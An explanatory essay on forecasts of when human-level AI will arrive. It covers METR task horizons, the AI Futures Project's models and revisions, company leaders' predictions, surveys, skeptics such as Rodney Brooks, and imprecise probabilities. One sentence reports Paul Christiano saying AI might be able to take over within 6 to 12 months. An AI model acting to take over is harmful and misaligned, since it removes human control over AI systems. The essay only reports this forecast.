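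Even perfect coding would not automate research if the harder part is deciding what to work on, an ability forecasters call research taste. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did badly on some tasks in METR's November update that require judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. One reason may be that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics but not in choosing a research direction.

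Some evidence points the other way. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes the most detailed forecasts of this kind, cited preliminary results in August 2026 that put the model Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. But those tests also had checkable answers, so they can't show whether the skill carries over to questions without them. Coding skill and research taste are also not enough for physical work such as wiring a house. Someone who expects AI to match people at such work within a few years must also believe that automated research would solve robotics quickly, and task horizons don't measure whether it would.

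### How the AI Futures Project builds its forecast

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts a series of milestones:

- An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
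- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

Its computer model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for software improvements that get more out of the same chips. Each forecaster estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The model then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, including growth from AI helping with research.

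The group first used METR's task horizon to estimate what an automated coder would need. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, and people disagree about how much the doubling time will keep shrinking as AI improves. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate.

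Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the first number, which is hard to measure. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. The full model is more complicated, but it depends on the same kind of judgment about the present.

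A third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters estimate how revenue has risen with a general index of AI capability, extend the curve, and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. All three methods gave similar dates in August, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with independent inputs, because the same people chose the numbers for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

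The published dates also depend on the forecasters' judgment. Eli Lifland, another author, moves the model's date later to allow for unnoticed mistakes. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Anthropic's surveys implied that uplift was doubling about every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it was slower. In the calculation above, that change alone shifts the date by about six months.

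### Why its dates keep moving

The group moved its dates later at the end of 2025, when a new version of its model used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. It moved them earlier again during 2026.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
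| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. METR had revised its data, and new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the task horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. So perhaps a third of the 18-month shift came from a changed opinion about what an automated coder would need, not from faster measured progress.

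The group also checks its dates by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They later raised this to about 75%, a pace at which the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The dates moved sharply in November, after METR published a report on Anthropic based on 11 weeks of studying the company's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in its own research. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times faster. In August, even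 the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an effect this large by November below 4%.

All of the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so the expected dates would be later if governments or companies might do so.

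The new forecast depends heavily on one report, and outsiders can't check the most important part of it. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. People also disagree about what caused the speed-up. 80,000 Hours says METR ruled out more computing power as the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, the speed-up will last only as long as the spending keeps growing, and it is much weaker evidence that AI has begun to improve itself.

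Some people who take short timelines seriously think the group's forecast is too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why the report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace. If forecasters had believed the companies, they would have moved their dates months earlier.

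### Company heads and commentators

The leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates, so whether to believe them is a separate question. In October 2026, Hassabis gave 2028 or 2029 as his date for AGI, a term he has generally used to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, has hardly changed his date. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, and again in 2023, when he described AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically do.

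Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but says it is unlikely to come true. It also says Anthropic should have given intermediate predictions, so that people could check whether it was on track before the deadline.

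Predicting early dates helps these companies attract investors, employees and attention from governments, so a leader who privately expected AGI in 2045 would have good reasons to talk about 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that the predictions are still evidence. If nobody at the AI companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must count at least slightly in its favor. They add that researchers they respect say the same in private, where there is less to gain from exaggerating.

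Some invented numbers show how slight the evidence from company leaders' predictions could be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that leaders would predict AGI within a few years if it were that close, and a 60% chance that they would do so even if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who began at 50% should rise only to 60%. Because leaders have a strong motive to make this prediction, we would learn more if they all declined to make it. The ratio would then be 10 to 40, and the same listener should drop to 20%.

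A change in a forecast can be more informative than the forecast. Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025 and gave a different answer in October 2026, though he had the same employer and much the same incentives. A constant tendency to exaggerate would make both answers too early but wouldn't explain the change. His incentives may have shifted somewhat, however, as competition between the companies grew.

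Commentators who don't run AI companies have moved in the same direction. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Zvi reports that around the same time, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Patel that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasters have no AI product to sell, but alarming predictions can attract an audience. They were also responding to much of the same evidence, including METR's report on Anthropic, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

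### Forecasting sites and forums

Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who signs up. Each member spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In 2020 the median date for its main question on AGI was roughly fifty years away. By December 2024 it had moved about four decades earlier, to 2031.

The question defines AGI unusually concretely, as a single system that can pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and score highly on a broad exam and a set of programming problems. This makes it easier to agree on whether AGI has arrived, but the date depends on whichever test takes longest to pass, so an AI that could do every desk job would not count until it could also assemble the car.

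Metaculus members can see the current median before they answer. Someone with no strong opinion can stay close to it, which may be wise, since it probably reflects more knowledge than one person has. But if a hundred members copy the median, it looks better supported even though they have added no new information.

The same thing happens in forum discussions, where it is easier to see. In the LessWrong thread on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one researcher first placed their dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at their own numbers more carefully, they decided they were close to Lifland on both the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, and remarked that their views weren't very stable. Many informed people arrive at a date this way. They find forecasters they trust, place themselves somewhere nearby, and adjust. If Kokotajlo also adjusts his inputs toward the opinions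 of researchers he respects, the agreement among them partly reflects their influence on one another.

Other dates come mostly from intuition, even when the forecaster starts with a calculation. The Random Archivist, in *2027*, a blog post from November 2026, describes asking one AI model to calculate when AI would begin to improve itself without human help, and a second model to check the answer. The blogger thought the result was too cautious and predicted 2027 instead. Halstead did something similar when he lowered the model's 70% to 60%, but he published both numbers and his reasons, so a reader can see how much of the forecast is intuition and undo the adjustment.

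In a February 2026 survey, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and other work on extreme risks, asked attendees when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. For a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

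That is a narrow spread compared with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the middle 70% of AI researchers ranged from 7 to 50 years for HLMI. The leaders may know more about the subject, but people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to build a career around its dangers or to attend such a meeting. A group selected this way would mostly agree whether or not it was right. Several respondents said that including physical jobs made their answers later, and one said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

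### What the public expects

Most of the public have no model and don't follow any forecaster, yet in the best-known American survey they gave earlier dates than the experts. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, published in 2019, reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents estimated the chance that machines would be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. Their median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When GovAI combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the chance reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

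The public's definition was easier to satisfy than the researchers', which required machines to beat all humans at every task. GovAI doubts that this explains the 35-year gap, partly because an earlier pilot survey with a different definition had also produced early dates. The question format doesn't explain the gap either, because GovAI gave people fixed years and asked for probabilities, which leads to later dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

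Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, found a smaller gap in the same direction. In his 2018 comparison, which GovAI cites, the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. His non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in AI than the average American.

The American date may be early because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Half of the answers for 2028 were between 30% and 70%, about what one would expect if many respondents were staying near the middle of the scale. A person who does this for the earliest year on the form has predicted human-level AI within ten years, perhaps without meaning to. People with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median of 50% for 2028, hardly different from everyone else.

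## The view that it is decades or centuries away

People who expect a long wait usually point to the field's history. AI researchers have said since the 1950s that human-level machines were close, and each time the methods of the day turned out to lack something that people have. Today's methods may also lack abilities that nobody yet knows how to build, and nobody can predict when someone will find out how. Robots improve more slowly than software, and companies take years to reorganize around either. On this view, METR's task horizons measure the part of intelligence that is easiest for computers, and the rest could take many more decades.

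### The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a small group of researchers elected for long-standing contributions to the field. On his behalf, the AAAI asked 193 fellows when we would achieve superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is a higher bar than human-level AI. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

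| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, in an article arguing that experts don't see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows and concluded that, for 92.5% of the respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. One fellow commented: "Centuries most likely. But not never."

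Without the comment, nobody could have told that this fellow meant centuries. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042, 26 years away, had to tick the same "more than 25 years" box as one who expected it in 2516, 500 years away. Etzioni could have learned how many fellows agreed with the comment by splitting that box at 50 and 100 years. He also didn't ask for probabilities, so a fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably have ticked the same box.

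Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll but still worried about the danger. They point out that Etzioni had asked only about timing and not about threats, and argue that by his logic we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. Bostrom had asked about both timing and threats, and he thought the median dates in his own surveys left too little probability for late arrival.

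They also saw no conflict between the two sets of results. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of even human-level AI, so it was unsurprising that most fellows put superintelligence at least that far off. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. But that also reads too much into the poll, because a fellow who gave superintelligence a 60% chance of ever arriving had no option that matched, and "more than 25 years" was the closest.

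In a response printed under the reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said that they still disagreed on the details of the argument and that time would tell.

### Broken promises and missing ideas

The field's early promises did lasting damage to its reputation. The AAAI (2025) report on the future of AI research says over-promising caused several "winters", periods when interest and funding dried up, and that many machine learning researchers later avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom.

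This history is a good reason to distrust a confident early date, but it doesn't support any particular late one. Researchers who have learned to be cautious can also overestimate how long progress will take. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that in 2022 the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

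The argument that essential ideas are missing is stronger, and in 2025 many researchers accepted some form of it. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, brought together 24 experienced researchers, who examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and surveyed the wider community. The survey had 475 participants, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel's list of what current systems lack includes long-term planning, continual learning, and a structured, human-like memory of past events.

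AAAI let people choose their topics, so some of those 475 people may not have answered the question about scaling. Only 36% answered the questions in the *AI Perception vs. Reality* chapter, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body.

A more common mistake is to quote the 76% as evidence that AGI is far off, when AAAI asked whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail but somebody will find the missing idea in 2028 would answer "unlikely". Another who thinks scaling will work, but only with computers that nobody will be able to afford before 2060, would answer "likely" despite expecting AGI much later.

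Many people think that AGI still needs a new idea and that it will arrive soon anyway. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it was at most five years away. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have given both answers.

It is also unclear what would count as scaling up current approaches. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that companies haven't simply enlarged the GPT-1 model of 2018. They have changed its architecture, gathered data in new ways, and added reasoning and the ability to act as an agent. She prefers to ask whether this whole branch of technology is a good one to be on. If AGI arrived in 2030 through ten more changes of that size, both the 76% and the people who disagreed with them could say they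 had been right.

Dwarkesh Patel gave a clear version of the missing-idea argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He observed that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A human-like learner would pick up such skills on the job, as a new employee does. Patel argued that this laborious training would be pointless if the companies were close to building such a learner.

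Patel still thinks the ability is missing, but no longer thinks this means a long wait. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, but also says it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. These claims are consistent if AI itself discovers how to provide the missing ability. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI has taken over AI research, weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do will quickly disappear.

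So the argument from missing ideas now depends on whether AI can have those ideas, and progress in 2026 made that possibility much harder to dismiss. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Anyone who said in 2016 that a proof needed ideas beyond today's methods would have been wrong. But a computer can check every line of a proof, whereas researchers looking for a new way for machines to learn also have to run large experiments, which take time and chips however clever the researchers are.

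### Hands, homes and slow adoption

In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec noted that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an expert than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, explains how this supports the view that human-level AI is far off. Grasping and moving evolved over a far longer period than abstract reasoning, so they may take much more computation to reproduce. Loading a dishwasher may be harder for a machine than solving a doctoral-level problem, but it impresses us less because nearly everyone can do it.

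Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Robot makers' videos mostly show a slow pinch between two fingers, he writes, while people can grasp things they can't see and handle several small objects in one hand. Demonstrations in front of an audience rely on a remote human operator. Even so, one company head has promised humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which continues the over-promising that Brooks complains of.

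Recent progress has weakened this reason for expecting a long wait less than any of the others. It doesn't support an estimate of centuries, though. In its chapter on robots, the AAAI panel says that nobody can yet build a machine with human-level performance across a broad range of physical tasks, but it sees no intrinsic obstacle and thinks researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

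Brooks also expects adoption to be slow. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that software usually takes another twenty years or more to spread, and that a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. By August 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

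Those cars still need human help. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and many sent requests for a human to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks takes this as a warning that a machine can look independent while unseen staff handle the hard cases.

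A reader of Brooks's blog asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, and Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. His examples are good evidence about technologies that people have to develop and install themselves, but weaker evidence about AI that might do part of that work.

Slow adoption also can't delay HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), because both depend only on what machines could do. Slow progress in robotics does delay both, but it doesn't delay AGI as LEAP defines it.

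### Test scores and ordinary work

AI learns fastest the skills where a computer can check the answer, and these are also the easiest to test. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that high test scores therefore exaggerate how useful AI is in a normal job, where different people may give conflicting feedback and several results may be acceptable. A language model writes excellent emails, but it can't easily follow up on last week's discussion with a colleague if it doesn't know what was said.

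Critics of METR's task horizons make much the same point. The best reply is to look at evidence from real work instead of tests, and that evidence changed quickly. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI agents were "slop" and that it would take another decade to make them work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that two months later he tried some new coding agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

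One programmer's experience doesn't show that agents can do other jobs. When Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader with an office job objected that he used AI all day and saw nothing of the kind. OpenAI's figures are consistent with both experiences. Its agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October, but still failed at more than half. There is a gap between test results and useful work, but in software it has been narrowing within months. Anyone who argues that human-level AI is several decades away has to assume that the gap will persist in other fields.

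### Who expects a long wait now

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a later date than most people who follow AI closely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that in November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. But he also gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. The two agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case.

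Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress greatly. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence that the loop would last long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study that supports this doubt. It found that the biggest past algorithmic advances depended on large increases in hardware, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might soon run out of experiments they could run. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence for the loop, but ten years of progress in six months would require a twentyfold speed-up.

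Hastings-Woodhouse expects that companies won't be able to keep scaling up their systems at the present rate much past 2030, because a single computing cluster would by then cost about $1 trillion. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year would start to fall. Someone who accepts this can think AGI by 2030 is quite likely and still leave a lot of probability for the second half of the century.

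Brooks gives dates of a different sort. On January 1, 2018 he published a long table of predictions, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, went through the table again in mid-2026. The ones that bear on human-level AI are still open:

- an AI that lives through continuous time as a mouse does, with no day a repeat of another: no earlier than 2030
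- a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: no earlier than 2048
- a robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans: not in his lifetime, by which he means not before 2050

These dates are lower bounds, not medians. "No earlier than 2048" is correct if the dog-like robot appears in 2049, in 2400 or never. It shows that Brooks thinks such a robot very unlikely before 2048, but not when he expects one. He now thinks his 2018 dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when those years come because he only said "no earlier than".

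Brooks doesn't treat all of AI as distant in his table, either. In 2018 he expected conversational agents that could keep track of a long context to be in use by 2025. His late dates are for robots and for the kind of understanding that animals and children have. His dates for robots may soon conflict with Erdil's forecast that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. They could both be right, though, because a robot that folds laundry well may be clumsy at everything else.

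Other well-known doubters write more about work than about machine intelligence. In an April 2026 report on AI and jobs, the Carnegie Endowment called the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu "the patient". All three expect AI to change work slowly.

### How "long timelines" became shorter

Ten years ago, a "long timeline" for human-level AI might have meant centuries. The phrase now usually means a few decades, and sometimes less than two.

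| Date | Who | Event | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | An AAAI fellow | Superintelligence | "Centuries most likely" |
| June 2017 | Robin Hanson | Human-level AI, without copying a brain | Two to four centuries |
| June 2017 | Brooks | Machines recognizably as intelligent and conscious as people | Well over a century |
| 2025 | Erdil | US economic growth above 5% a year | 30 to 35 years |
| October 2025 | Hastings-Woodhouse, on what counts as "long" | AGI | 22 years |
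| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 14 years |

The 2025 estimate comes from a podcast in which the research group Epoch AI paired two of its staff because their timelines were so far apart. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* describes Erdil's timelines as relatively long and Matthew Barnett's as relatively short. Both forecast when US economic growth would pass 5% a year, presumably because of AGI. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil gave a median of 2055 to 2060, and Barnett gave 2035 to 2040. By November 2026, Erdil's date for full automation was at the late end of the range Barnett gave in 2025.

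The events in the table differ, so some of the change could come from people forecasting easier things, but Erdil's statements suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In 2025 he told Patel that it would take about three decades, until around 2055, to automate everything a remote worker can do. If "full automation" also includes physical work, he has since forecast a harder event about 15 years earlier than that.

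Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in October 2025 that the 2047 date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey would now count as "long timelines". The same article cites a post by Toner with several examples of former skeptics who had come to think AGI possible within ten years. 80,000 Hours also writes that many skeptics now concede that AGI could be here within 20 years. These people may still have much later medians, since thinking AGI could arrive by a certain date is different from expecting it by then.

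Not everyone with a long timeline has shortened it. Brooks has kept his dates, and says that on the whole they have proved slightly too optimistic. The AI Impacts date for FAOL was still 2098 in December 2024, and LEAP's experts give a 20% chance that no majority of their panel will recognize AGI before 2100. People with long timelines have a smaller part in the public argument, which is now largely between those who say 2027 and those who say 2040. In Etzioni's poll, only six of the 80 fellows chose the range of 10 to 25 years, which would have included 2040, and none chose an earlier one.

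## The view that nobody knows, and what saying so conveys

Forecasters who expect human-level AI in 2027 and those who expect it in 2040 both think there is enough evidence to support a date. Others think there isn't, including some of the people who have warned about AI the longest.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, surveys of AI researchers all support the conclusion that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know." In a poll at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, the median date for human-level AI was 2045, but some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

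Disagreement proves that many of the researchers are wrong, but their answers still have some value. If ten people lift a parcel and guess weights from 10 to 50 pounds, most of the guesses are wrong, yet someone who hasn't lifted it has good reason not to expect 200 pounds. The institute's position is narrower than "we simply don't know" suggests. It rejects the claims that superhuman AI will certainly come this century and that it certainly won't. It recommends starting safety research now because the work could take decades, much as people insure their homes without thinking a fire is likely.

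In 2011 the mathematician John Baez was deciding whether to work on environmental problems, and he asked Eliezer Yudkowsky roughly when AI might change the outlook. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied that he had no idea when AI would show up, but would be shocked if it took another century, unless civilization collapsed first. He added that if someone inferred a median date from his behavior, with half of his planning effort going to earlier dates and half to later ones, it would probably be around 2030. In a later comment he said that he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make something up.

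His reason was that AI was still a basic research problem. Problems nobody understands always feel very hard, but that feeling isn't evidence that a solution is far away. A breakthrough might make the rest easy, or it might reveal another twenty years of work. Yudkowsky has also called naming particular years harmful, because he fears that any probability he states will be worse than the intuition behind it. But he acknowledged in December 2021 that his behavior seemed to reveal a distribution with a median.

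Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still decline to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book, they separate easy calls from hard ones. They say they know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous, but that its arrival date is a hard call they can't make. They point out that when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

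Someone can be sure of an outcome but unsure of its timing, as when an engineer is confident that a corroding bridge will fail but doesn't know the year. But confidence about the outcome needs its own argument. Not everyone accepts that such AI will arrive eventually. A quarter of the AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's poll said that superintelligence would never come.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Metaculus, where the community's date for the first general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. They take this as a sign of how often progress surprises forecasters. But both revisions were toward earlier dates, and if the forecasters had merely been ignorant, we would expect some revisions toward later dates as well. The forecasters could also have revised too little each time, which would be a reason to predict an earlier date rather than to give no date.

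### When the evidence is too thin for one number

Some philosophers go further and say that a person can be right to have no exact probability. Suppose you have tossed one coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads. You have never tossed a second coin, which may be bent. If you must give the chance of heads, you will probably say 50% for both, but that number doesn't show that only the first answer has much evidence behind it.

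The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the alternative, representing a belief as a set of probabilities. It compares the set to a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion and together represent one person's beliefs. Every member says about 50% for the tested coin, but their opinions on the untested coin range from 0% to 100%. On this view, someone who knows little about AI might honestly report a range of 5% to 60% for human-level AI arriving within ten years, with no reason to prefer any number in that range.

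A coin toss is a misleadingly easy case for assigning a precise probability, because a coin has only two sides and nothing favors either. The encyclopedia borrows a harder case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a man on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No number seems right for the chance that the next object is also toothpaste, and it isn't obvious what an even spread of probability would be. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive looks more like predicting what is in that bag than like predicting a coin toss. Ordinary decisions can be hard in the same way. Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* gives the example of a graduate who is considering medical school and can't put exact odds on succeeding there.

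Spreading probability evenly doesn't solve the problem, because there is often more than one way to do it. Suppose a delivery van is 60 miles away and will average between 20 and 60 miles an hour, so the trip will take between one and three hours. Spreading probability evenly over the hours gives the van a 50% chance of arriving within two hours. Spreading it evenly over the speeds gives 75%, because any speed above 30 is fast enough, even though both methods are meant to express the same ignorance. AI forecasters face this choice too, since an even spread over years and an even spread over rates of progress lead to different odds.

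People also treat known and unknown odds differently when they bet. In a problem from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the chances of drawing each color, the first preference implies that *r* > *b*, but the second implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*.

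People who insist on exact probabilities call this a bias, but defenders of imprecise probabilities say it can be reasonable to prefer bets with known odds. Similarly, someone could prefer a lottery ticket with a known 30% chance of winning to a bet on AGI by 2034, without believing that AGI by then is less than 30% likely.

Exact probabilities can capture more of the difference between the two coins than they first seem to, because they also determine how far new evidence should move a belief. If you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one head raises the estimate for the untested coin from 50% to 67%, but another head raises the estimate for a coin that has already landed heads 50 times in 100 to only about 50.5%. A forecaster can therefore give a median of 2034 and admit that next month's news might shift it by years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects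 that this difference still doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin.

Very wide sets also have a serious fault, which is that new evidence may barely narrow them. Vallinder examines this known problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, while granting that evidence is often too poor for an exact belief. Suppose the committee for the untested coin includes every possible opinion, however stubborn. After a thousand tosses, half of them heads, most members have moved close to 50%. But some were so sure of heads at the start that they still say 99%, and others still say 1%, so the range is almost as wide as before.

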